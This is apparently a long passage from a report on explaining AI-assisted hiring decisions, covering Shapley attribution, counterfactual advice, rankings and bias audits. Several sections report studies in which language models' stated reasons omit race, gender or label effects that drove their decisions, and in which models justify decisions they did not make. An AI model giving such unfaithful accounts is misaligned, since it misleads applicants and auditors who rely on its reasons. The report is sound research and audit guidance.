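Applicants already try to game AI interviews when employers tell them little. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed about 18,000 Reddit posts, comments and replies about AI interviews and talked with 17 applicants. People complained that companies did not tell them how the systems worked, and some justified using workarounds by saying the process was unfair. In the largest job-seeking forum in the sample, about a third of the material concerned strategic self-presentation. People who post on Reddit about AI interviews are hardly typical applicants, but their behaviour shows that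 withholding information does not prevent gaming, and the resentment it causes may encourage some of it.

Applicants who do not know the criteria also act on guesses. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* summarises twelve studies with 13,342 participants on how people present themselves when they think AI is assessing them. Participants stressed their analytical abilities and played down intuition and emotion. An employer looking for an empathetic care worker could lose good candidates because they guessed wrongly what the software was assessing.

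This is a problem for the vague notice at the start of the section, which mentions AI but leaves applicants to guess the criteria. In an article for managers, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), who conducted the research, recommend "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. That should correct false guesses, though applicants may then exaggerate the qualities the employer names. This risk is greatest when a questionnaire asks people to describe themselves.

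Language models have made cosmetic changes much easier. Anyone can give a chatbot a CV and a job advert and ask it to tailor the CV to the advert. This doesn't require the scoring rules, so keeping them secret offers little protection. Economists treat the result as a signalling problem. A carefully tailored cover letter could once suggest that the applicant was able or keen, partly because it took effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) both examine what happens to such signals when generative AI can do the writing. If everyone can produce a tailored letter in a minute, the employer learns less from receiving one, whether or not it has published its criteria.

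Employers can also plan for gaming. In the model in *Strategic Classification*, the employer chooses a rule knowing that applicants will see it and adjust their data if the gain is worth the effort. In tests on real data, rules designed this way were more accurate than standard ones even when there was only a little gaming, though according to the paper, a good rule may have to stay secret in some cases. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants can also make real improvements. A firm that expects gaming sets a stricter cut-off, which can make improvement a better choice for applicants than manipulation.

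A stricter cut-off can penalise applicants who don't polish their CVs. In the running example, if polishing can add five points to a score, the employer might raise the cut-off from 65 to 70. An applicant who scores 66 without polishing then fails, while one who deserves 65 but polishes gets through. The employer can avoid this by scoring something that polishing cannot change much, such as a sample of the work done under supervision.

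## How is a score turned into reasons about one person?

Applicants who know the scoring rule may still want to know how it affected them. Suppose an employer hiring technicians gives 3 points for each year of experience, 20 points for a licence and half a point for each mark on a test out of 100. It rejects anyone who scores below 60. One applicant has 4 years' experience, no licence and a test result of 60, and so scores 12 + 0 + 30 = 42. Applicants average 6 years' experience and 64 marks, and 60% have the licence, so the average score is 18 + 12 + 32 = 62.

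The employer could tell the rejected applicant which facts lowered the score, what would have changed the result, or how the applicant differs from a similar person who passed. Each explanation takes a minute to work out for this employer's rule. Most of the difficulties with complex models also arise with this rule.

### Dividing the gap among the facts

Feature attribution divides the 20-point gap between this applicant and the average.

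| Fact | Average applicant | This applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 years (18 points) | 4 years (12 points) | −6 |
| Licence | 60% have one (12 points) | None (0 points) | −12 |
| Test | 64 marks (32 points) | 60 marks (30 points) | −2 |
| Total | 62 | 42 | −20 |

The missing licence accounts for 12 of the 20 points, so it is the main reason. Each fact's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, and the order of the facts doesn't change the result.

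The order in which facts are changed starts to matter when they interact. If the employer adds a 10-point bonus for anyone with both a licence and at least five years' experience, a licensed person with 6 years' experience and 64 marks on the test scores 18 + 20 + 32 + 10 = 80. The gap between that person and our applicant is now 38 points. We can divide it among the facts by changing the licensed person's facts into our applicant's, one at a time. Removing the licence first lowers the score by 30 points, because the bonus goes with it, and reducing the experience then lowers it by 6. Reducing the experience first lowers the score by 16, and removing the licence then lowers it by 20. The test accounts for 2 points in either order.

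The Shapley value resolves this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains among players who cooperate in a game. The licence comes before experience in half of the orders, so its share is 25, the average of 30 and 20. Experience gets 11 and the test gets 2, for a total of 38.

Standke, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, give the general formula, which for fact i is:

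φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In the formula, n is the number of facts, and S is any group of facts that leaves out i. The sum (Σ) runs over all such groups, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of facts in the group. The value v(S) is the change in score when the facts in S take the applicant's values and the others keep the comparison values. The second bracket is the effect of changing fact i after the facts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With three facts, this share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. For the licence, the sum is −30/3 − 20/6 − 30/6 − 20/3 = −25.

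SHAP, a popular program for explaining machine-learning models, applies this formula by comparing the applicant with a whole pool of people. It holds the facts in S at the applicant's values and averages the score over possible values of the rest. An exact calculation has to consider every group of facts (*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, 2024). Three facts make 8 groups, but thirty make more than a billion, so for complex models the software often uses a random sample of groups. Two runs can then give slightly different shares, and two reasons of nearly equal size might swap places.

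### The choice of comparison

The licence was the main reason only because the comparison was with all applicants. Suppose applicants without a licence average 4.5 years' experience and 64 marks on the test, which gives them an average score of 45.5. Our applicant is 3.5 points below that average, with 2 points lost on the test, 1.5 on experience and none on the licence. The test is now the main reason, although the applicant and the scoring rule have not changed.

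Both calculations are correct. The first is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know, since the second removes the fact that kept most of the group out. An employer could choose a comparison that hides an awkward reason, so it should always name the group it used.

Correlated facts cause a different problem. Suppose the employer's software also receives the number of years since each applicant left school, gives it no weight, and finds that it always rises and falls exactly with experience. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *ShaRP*, fill in the facts outside the group S with values from the pool, whatever the applicant's known facts are. On that method experience keeps all 6 of its points. The definition that Standke and colleagues give fills them in from people who share the known facts. Either figure then reveals the other, so whichever comes first takes the 6 points,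 and on average each gets 3. (Standke and colleagues go on to assume that the quantities they study are independent, in which case the methods agree.)

A model that learns its weights from data can also split the points between two closely related figures. It could give 3 points a year to experience alone, or 1.5 to each figure and adjust everyone's total by a constant. Every applicant's score would be the same distance from the average either way, but the stated reasons would differ. It may be better to report closely related facts as one reason.

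### What would have changed the result

With a licence, our applicant would have scored 62 and passed. Ten years' experience or a test result of 96 would also have been enough, since either would have brought the score to exactly 60. Many combinations would have worked too, such as 7 years' experience and a test result of 78. All of these are correct counterfactual explanations, and the employer has to choose which to send.

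One rule is to prefer the explanation that changes the fewest facts, a property that *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls sparsity. But changing one fact can still be hard. Getting the licence and reaching ten years of work each change only one fact, though the second would take six more years.

Another rule is to prefer the change that takes the person the least effort, which requires assigning an amount of effort to every change. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses a common formula in which effort rises with the square of each change. If we apply this formula to our applicant's experience and test result without adjusting the units, it recommends 5.8 more years of experience and one more mark, because it treats a year and a mark as equally hard to gain. Rescaling the facts by how much they vary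 among applicants avoids this absurd result, but how much a fact varies doesn't measure how hard it is to change.

de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability*, tested counterfactuals on data from VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders, Belgium. Their model took a person's skills and qualifications, out of about 5,000 possible ones, and predicted how many vacancies they would at least partly fit. The top tenth counted as having a high "job reach". For people below that level, a search program changed the most promising skill first, then added others until the prediction crossed the line. In a sample of 1,000 CVs it needed 3.33 changes on average and took 56 seconds per person.

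The researchers also changed the facts that SHAP and LIME ranked highest. LIME, another attribution program, approximates a complex model with a simple one around a single case. The table gives the share of people whose prediction became favourable.

| Facts changed | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 20.4% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 27.2% | 100% |

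The search was bound to do well because it is designed only to move the score across the threshold, whereas the other two programs are designed to explain the score. The result still matters to a job seeker choosing a course, because it shows that even an accurate list of the biggest factors is a poor guide to what to learn.

De Oliveira and colleagues then asked which skills an institution should teach people in IT. Adding the five skills that employers requested most often moved 5.9% of people into the high group, while adding the five that appeared most often in the counterfactuals moved 78.4%. These are changes in a model's predictions. Nobody took the courses and then looked for work, so the study does not show that the advice would get anyone a job.

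### Changes that people cannot make

Unless a programmer rules out impossible changes, a search program may propose that a 40-year-old become 30, or that someone gain a degree without getting any older. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a person whose application would succeed if their salary rose from 7,000 to 9,000. A pay rise in their current job would be enough, but a new job at the higher salary would not, because changing jobs alters other facts that the model uses.

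Readers also assume things that a counterfactual does not guarantee. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who takes two years to reach the income and bank balance the bank named. She assumes that the advice still holds now that she is two years older, and that exceeding the targets can do no harm. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. Under our employer's points rule, more experience and more marks always help, so the second assumption is safe.

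Sometimes only the employer can change the result. In a hiring example in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025), the recruiter wants someone qualified in accounting and the applicant cannot obtain that qualification, so the result would change only if the recruiter's preference did. This gives the applicant nothing to work on, but knowing it could save them from applying for similar jobs. Yang and Zhu show more generally that when a score adds up weighted facts and the ones a person can change carry no weight, no effort will reverse the rejection. An employer in that position should tell the applicant so rather than search for encouraging advice.

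People who want to contest a decision may need to ask about something the standard explanation leaves out. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes letting them put repeated "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker. In its example, a case worker who knew the mental health history of a job applicant called Behm could suggest asking how his personality test had affected the decision. That question may never come up if the employer only tells him the easiest way to be accepted.

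### Pointing to a similar case

The employer could instead show our applicant someone similar who passed. The software rescales the facts so that it can compare years with marks, measures how far each past applicant is from this one, and picks the nearest who passed. Suppose that person had 5 years' experience, a licence and 62 marks, and scored 66. The nearest other rejected applicant had 5 years, no licence and 66 marks, and scored 48. Most readers who saw both would notice that only the one who passed had a licence.

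Using a real case avoids the risk that a search program will invent a person with an impossible combination of facts. But the real person may differ from the applicant in several ways at once, and the applicant cannot tell which differences mattered. Pliatsika and colleagues address this by calculating Shapley values with the other person as the comparison. Here, the 24-point gap divides into 20 points for the licence, 3 for experience and 1 for the test.

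The privacy problem is harder to solve. De Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone with background information may be able to identify the real person a counterfactual is based on. In a small trade, an applicant might recognise a colleague from the description "a licensed technician with five years' experience who recently applied to this employer". The employer could describe a typical successful applicant instead, but the comparison would be less precise.

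### Models that people can read

Our employer scores applicants with a points table, so it does not need a separate program to find the reasons for a score. It can send the applicant the table with their own figures filled in. The applicant can check the addition, notice that the CV parser has recorded 4 years' experience instead of 6, and work out how any change in the figures would affect the score, without asking the employer.

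A small decision tree is just as direct. Suppose the employer first asks whether the applicant has a licence. Applicants with a licence pass if they score at least 50 marks on the test, and applicants without one pass if they have at least ten years' experience. Our applicant has no licence, 4 years' experience and 60 marks. The path through the tree is the whole explanation: "You do not have a licence, and you have less than ten years' experience." The test mark was not used on this path. The other branch shows that the applicant would have passed with a licence, because 60 marks is above 50.

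With a complex model, the attribution or counterfactual comes from a second calculation, which may not give the real reasons. A readable model avoids much of this problem, but only to the extent that its inputs are readable. If the "test result" is a rating that another system derived from a video interview, the points table shows that the applicant lost 2 points for it, but not how the other system arrived at 60 marks.

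### When only the best ten go through

Suppose the employer drops the cut-off of 60 and interviews the ten highest scorers. The cut-off is then the score of the last successful person, as *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) explains. If the tenth person scored 75, a licence would still bring our applicant to 62, but that would no longer be enough. To match the tenth person's score, they would need the licence and 26 more marks on the test, or 15 years' experience without the licence. A higher test mark alone would not be enough, because they would need 126 out of 100.

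Attribution is also harder for rankings, because the usual Shapley calculation explains a single number and, as *RankSHAP* (2024) points out, a ranking is an order. Pliatsika and colleagues address this by calculating how each fact changes one person's position, or their presence among the top few. The facts that matter most for the rank can differ from those that matter most for the score. In a ranking of computer science departments, interdisciplinary research contributed most to Texas A&M University's score, and theory lowered it. Systems research contributed most to the university's rank, and theory helped slightly.

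Even a readable formula can mislead people about a ranking. In another of their examples, a college gives 40% of the weight to school grades, 40% to an admission test and 20% to an essay, and takes the top four of eight applicants. Ranking the applicants on the essay alone, with ties broken by their order in the list, selects the same four. This happens because the top six have the same combined total for grades and test, though some did better on one and some on the other, so only the essay separates them. If the college wrote to applicants that "grades and test results count most", it would describe the formula correctly but be wrong about what decided the places.

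When scores are close, the reasons for a person's exact rank can be trivial. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) measures how much the data about a person or institution can change before their rank moves significantly. In its invented ranking of universities by publications, the leader would fall to third with four fewer papers in one field, but would have to lose 17 to fall to fourth, so the top three are practically equal. Similarly, if the applicants in eighth to fourteenth place are within one point of each other, a couple of test marks can decide who gets an interview. The employer would do better to tell the applicant in eleventh place that several people were almost level than to present those marks as a weakness.

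Advice can also fail when many applicants follow it. Suppose the tenth-ranked applicant had scored 60, and twenty unlicensed applicants had scored between 42 and 59. The employer tells all twenty that a licence would have been enough. If they all get one and apply again against the same ten rivals, thirty people with scores of at least 60 will compete for ten places.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this with four sets of real income and credit records and two artificial ones. Rejected people who improved just enough to reach the old cut-off were hardly more likely to be accepted overall than if they had done nothing. Setting a higher target worked better but required more effort. In one of the income datasets, raising the limit on effort sixfold increased the share of rejected people who got in from 9.6% to 51.4% under Jabbari's method of personal targets.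 Giving everyone the same target got about the same share in with little more than half the effort. The simulation assumes that people who had already been accepted do not improve, which makes them easier to overtake than real rivals would be.

One version of Jabbari's method also withholds advice from people who are unlikely to benefit. This prevents wasted effort, but in another income dataset the system advised 84% of eligible men and only 67% of eligible women. An employer could instead give everyone the advice and a realistic idea of their chances, so that they can decide for themselves whether to act on it.

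Yang and Zhu's mathematical model suggests that repeated rounds of selection may entrench early differences between groups. The model's employer keeps resetting its weights to match the people it currently selects, so the first successful applicants set both the standard and the direction in which everyone else has to improve. The result doesn't draw on data from real employers, and an employer that fixes its weights in advance would avoid part of the mechanism.

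*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) discusses PhD applicants who might be advised to publish a paper at a leading conference. That can take longer than one admissions round, so advice that holds for only one round may give them a false sense of control. Our employer could show how the required score changes by telling an applicant, "A licence would have raised your score from 42 to 62. Tenth place needed 75 this year, and between 68 and 77 in the past three years." The employer promises nothing, and the applicant can see that the licence is worth having but will probably not be enough.

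### Reasons in job-matching systems

Most systems that researchers described in 2025 and 2026 explain matches to job seekers before they apply. Explaining a match is easier than explaining a rejection, because the job seeker can ignore a poor recommendation.

*JobMatchAI* (2026) presents a working website with something close to our points table. The site reads a user's CV and displays the extracted profile, so the user can catch parsing errors before they affect anything. It then shows a match percentage for each job, broken down by factors such as skills, experience, location and salary. Users can reorder the list by changing the weights. A rejected applicant can't do this with an employer's score, because its weights reflect the employer's preferences.

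*Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI* (2026) describes a more modest approach. For the search "remote junior data analyst London", the system shows the words shared by the search and the advert, the filters it applied, matching details such as seniority, and whether the result came mainly from shared words or from similar meaning. According to the paper, this does not fully explain the model's internal measure of similarity. Users can check the shared words against the advert, but they have little to check when the match is based on meaning.

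The professional network LinkedIn shows job seekers whether their fit with a vacancy is high, medium or low, and gives a written explanation if they click "Show Reason". *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains that one language model produces the rating and another writes the reasons. LinkedIn needs ratings 30 times as often as explanations, so building a separate small model for each is more efficient. The second model works from the same profile and job advert, and may also receive the rating. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the explanation consistent with the rating is a challenge. After the system went live, the rate at which people applied rose by 0.24%, and applications from qualified people rose by 0.28%. These figures measure what job seekers did, so they cannot show whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

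Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025), in *OKRA*, built a recommender that can explain the same match differently to a candidate and a company. It links people, skills, past jobs and vacancies in a network, and calculates a matching score from each side's perspective. The explanations come from "attention" values, which indicate how heavily the model used each item and link. These values don't normally show whether an item counted for or against the match, so the researchers designed the model to separate positive and negative contributions.

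Their system also processes only the first 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of each candidate's description and each job advert because of hardware constraints, and neither explanation would reveal this limit. An achievement mentioned only later in the description cannot raise the score, and a candidate who saw a list of the items that counted would not know to move it to the top.

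## Can the stated reasons be trusted?

Suppose the employer hiring technicians writes to our applicant, "Other candidates had more experience." The applicant has 4 years' experience and the average is 6, so the explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader. But it is not fully faithful, because a faithful explanation names the factors that produced the result. The letter omits the missing licence, which accounted for 12 of the 20 points between the applicant and the average, while experience accounted for only 6.

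In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that affected the result, and unsound if it names one that had no effect. The letter about experience is incomplete. It would be unsound if it cited the applicant's handwriting as a reason, because the employer does not score handwriting.

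Anyone with the points table can catch either fault. With a complex model, nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these measures can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models. Plausibility is easier to judge because a reader needs only the text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has paid too much attention to plausibility.

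### When two methods give different reasons

Programs that explain a finished score often give conflicting explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found frequent conflicts when comparing six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models. Of the practitioners interviewed for it, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

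*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the reasons in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Suppose one method ranks four reasons in the order licence, experience, test and location, and another moves the test to the top but keeps the rest in order. The correlation is then 0.4, and the main reason given in a rejection letter would be the licence under the first method and the test under the second.

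When two methods give different reasons, neither is necessarily wrong. They may measure different things, just as our applicant's main reason changed with the comparison group. An employer should therefore choose the method and the comparison group before seeing the results.

An explanation can also describe a simplified copy of the model. LIME works this way, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP the same way. Under the earlier rule with the 10-point bonus, a licence is worth 30 points to people with at least five years' experience and 20 to everyone else. A copy that scores each fact separately and adds up the points has to give the licence a single value. If half of the licensed people and half of the unlicensed people in the data have that much experience, the value will be about 25, which is wrong for everyone.

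The copy may fit some groups worse than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) cites an audit of LIME on data from finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice, in which the copy's accuracy differed substantially between protected groups. Researchers have also shown that a developer can make such explanations hide a discriminatory rule.

### Why a language model's reasons need not be the cause

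An employer can give a language model a CV and a job advert and ask for a verdict with a paragraph of reasons. The model writes its answer in sequence, so if the verdict comes first, the reasons after it can't have caused it. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but so can anything in the CV, including the applicant's name.

Language models can also justify decisions they did not make. Veldanda tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 80 scenarios (20 about hiring) in which the decision had already been made. The models wrote a justification for the stated decision and, apart from four technical failures, another for the opposite decision. A persuasive justification is therefore weak evidence of how a decision was made.

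*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the factors an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. To identify the factors that actually mattered, researchers change one detail and run the model again. Luo and colleagues give an example from this work in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, aged 54 and 26, with different strengths. The researchers ran the question 100 times, then swapped only the applicants' genders.

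| | Older man, younger woman | Older woman, younger man |
|---|---|---|
| Model preferred the older applicant | 26% | 70% |
| Explanations that credited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that credited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that credited gender | 0% | 0% |

The model preferred the woman both times. One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and another cited the older woman's life and work experience. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who saw only one version.

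### Experiments with hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on real CVs from IT workers, changing the names to signal race and gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With little other context, four open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) showed gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points between groups. When the researchers added details that an employer might include, such as Meta's description of its company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared across the open-weight and commercial models, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

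The written reasoning did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks searched the output of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the settings with significant gaps, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model trained to reason at length before answering, which in one setting recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name changed the recommendation for 63 CVs, and the model did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

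To test whether the names affected the models by signalling race and gender, the researchers found the patterns inside the open-weight models that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that associations with race and gender had caused them. But the prompts were still simpler than real screening, because they usually lacked a detailed job description.

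Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for hidden factors. A language model suggested details that might matter, and the software made two versions of each application that differed in one of them. Suppose that in 60 of 1,000 pairs only the version with a woman's name gets an interview, and in 20 only the version with a man's name does. The gap in interview rates is 4 percentage points, and a statistical test shows whether a 60–20 split could easily be chance. The software then checks the reasoning in those 80 pairs and reports gender as a hidden factor if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of them.

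The researchers ran this method on seven models from 2025, using 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job. They found hidden effects of gender in five models and of race in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points and in the same direction as in the earlier study. In a separate check, they secretly instructed a model to favour certain details, and the method caught 85% of these planted biases. The method can't find a factor that nobody thinks to test.

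Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographics unusually often. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its reasoning, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions give an auditor more to investigate, but they don't show how much race affected the decisions. In loan decisions, its reasoning sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant.

Newer models may react less to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 points. But the prompts were minimal and left out the realistic details that produced the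 gaps in 2025. The models also returned numbers without reasons, so the study did not test whether reasons had become more faithful.

The order in which candidates are presented can matter as well as their names. In the same study, candidates listed first ranked slightly higher. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that four open-weight models were more likely to pick the stronger of two CVs when it came second. The direction differed, but in both studies the result depended partly on order, which is not part of the CV. An applicant who reads about their strengths and weaknesses would probably not think to ask about it.

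A justification can also be wrong about the CV. Roy and colleagues created 210 CVs for 14 jobs, removed required qualifications from some, and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. When three qualifications were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For one software job, the missing qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version.

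Recent models are still swayed by influences they do not disclose. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents built on Claude and GPT models to grade texts that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. The agents gave higher marks to texts attributed to more capable models, and mostly did not disclose that the labels had affected the marks. A famous employer's name on a CV could plausibly have a similar effect, though this was not a hiring task.

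Asking for reasons can change the decision too. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the employer wanted only the top 10%. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for explanations may increase bias. If an employer asks for reasons only after an applicant complains, the explanation therefore describes a new run of the system, which might not reach the same decision.

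### Do the reasons tell us anything?

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's explanations help predict its other answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting whether an employee would soon leave. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different person, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. For example, an increase in correct predictions from 70% to 76% would remove 6 of the 30 points of error, or 20%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models had written for the same answers.

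However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Explanations can therefore be informative on average but too unreliable to settle one person's complaint.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also found that models' stated reasons partly matched their choices. They asked GPT-5-mini and three other small models to choose between drugs, policies or software products with four attributes each, and to name the attribute that mattered most. In 61% of cases, the named attribute matched the one the researchers had inferred from the model's earlier choices. Some mismatches may be the researchers' error, since their statistical model predicted only 80% of the choices.

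An employer can directly test a reason that says something is missing from a CV. If the system rejects someone for having no licence, the employer can check whether the CV lists one and, if it doesn't, add one and run the system again. Rastogi (2026) tried this method with small open-weight models and quiz questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was in the text. In one set of tests, adding a fact that really was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not hold up with other models. Checking the CV may therefore be more useful than changing it and rerunning the system.

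### Recruiters' reasons

Recruiters' explanations can be unfaithful as well. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The experiment did not record employers' reasons, but few would be likely to give the name as one. A recruiter who already prefers one candidate may stress experience if that candidate has more of it, and qualifications if the other candidate has more experience. The recruiter may sincerely believe this rationalisation.

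Replacing the software's reasons with a recruiter's therefore does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones. The recruiter may also be justifying the software's recommendation, since Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. One advantage of software is that an auditor can run it on a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, whereas a recruiter cannot forget a CV and read it afresh under another name.

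### What would make the reasons more trustworthy?

Stated reasons are most trustworthy when a readable rule makes the decision. *JobMatchAI* calculates its match percentage with an open formula, then gives the factor scores to a language model to put into words. The language model can't raise the percentage, and anyone can check its text against the scores. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) divides a match into eight readable parts, such as job title, seniority and certifications. An applicant could easily dispute "certification: missing", but a mark for seniority is harder to dispute because it approximates a language model's judgement.

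Luo and colleagues suggest changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their software removes every fact that is not among the stated reasons and runs the model again. For example, if gender is not a stated reason, the model makes its second decision from a CV that omits it. In tests on quiz questions with misleading hints, the correlation between the factors that influenced the answers and those given as reasons rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. In hiring, the software would also have to find proxies such as career gaps, which can reveal a candidate's gender even after every "she" is removed.

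Employers should also keep a record for each applicant of the CV as the system read it, the exact version of the model and prompt, the score, the cut-off and the reasons produced at the time. Roy and colleagues add that the record should separate a finding that someone has a qualification from a manager's permission to overlook its absence. Both lead to an interview, but only the finding is a fact about the applicant. They also recommend testing again after any change to the model or prompt, because earlier results may no longer apply.

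Tests that change one detail of an application need careful design. Keita and colleagues had older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, write recommendations for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. The women's recommendations contained more words for warmth, but mainly because the researchers had put words such as "understanding" into the women's CVs. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely made a significant difference. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually recognised a test when the applications were identical except for the names. They recommend using several question formats and planting a known bias to check that the test can detect it.

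Someone other than the vendor should run these tests. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that vendors' claims about reducing bias often lack evidence. The auditor needs the employer's records and permission to submit test CVs to the system as the employer has set it up. Testing the vendor's standard product is not enough, because in Karvonen and Marks's experiment a few paragraphs about the company changed who got an interview.

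## Which personal attributes should be shown, and can an explanation reveal discrimination?

According to Mashayekhi and colleagues, a recruitment system may use an applicant's job history, diplomas, skills, interests, location and how well they would fit in socially. Whether the applicant should be shown that an attribute affected the decision depends partly on the kind of attribute.

The employer should show any job-related facts that affected the result, such as a licence or years of experience. These are the easy case because the applicant usually supplied them and can check them.

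Protected characteristics are attributes on which the law forbids employers to discriminate, such as sex, race, age, religion and disability. The list varies between countries. People have an interest in knowing whether one of these counted against them, but employers have several reasons to hesitate before mentioning them, which the next part of this section considers.

A proxy is a permitted fact that stands in for a protected one. Career gaps can stand in for sex because women more often stop work to look after children, and a graduation year reveals a person's approximate age. Ordinary words can be proxies too. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) lists "calm", "professional" and "respectful" among the adjectives more typical of men's letters. The differences are small, but a model can combine many weak hints. The employer should show any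 proxy that affected the decision and disclose any link it knows of to a protected characteristic, because few applicants would suspect a word like "calm".

A recruitment system can infer attributes that applicants did not supply, such as reliability judged from employment history, and applicants may not know it has done so. They should see both the inference and the data behind it, and some laws require employers to disclose inferences. An applicant told only "low reliability" has nothing to correct, but one told "low reliability, because you had three jobs in two years" can reply that two of the jobs were temporary contracts.

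An attribute can belong to more than one of these kinds. "Five years' continuous experience" is a job-related fact, but it is also a proxy for gender if women's careers have more breaks.

### Should an explanation mention sex, race or age?

The main argument for showing a protected characteristic is that it gives the person evidence of discrimination. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) examined a model that guessed people's occupations after training on a biased set of biographies. For female surgeons, the word "she" counted most against the answer "surgeon", and for male nurses, "he" counted most against "nurse". A female surgeon who saw that explanation could use it to object without needing any statistics.

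Omitting the characteristic can also mislead. If a rejection letter gives the four main reasons and the applicant's age was the fifth, most readers would conclude that age played no part. Readers are misled in the same way when a language model's decision changes with the name on a CV but its written reasons mention only skills.

Conversely, a protected characteristic can look sinister when its use is harmless or even helpful. Suppose a test underestimates how well women will do the job, and the employer corrects the error with a model that takes sex into account, where the law allows it. A woman who reads "sex" in a list of factors may assume that it counted against her. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites research in which people changed their minds about such attributes after learning that using them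 made a model more accurate or evened out its errors between groups. The explanation should therefore give the direction of the effect and the reason for it.

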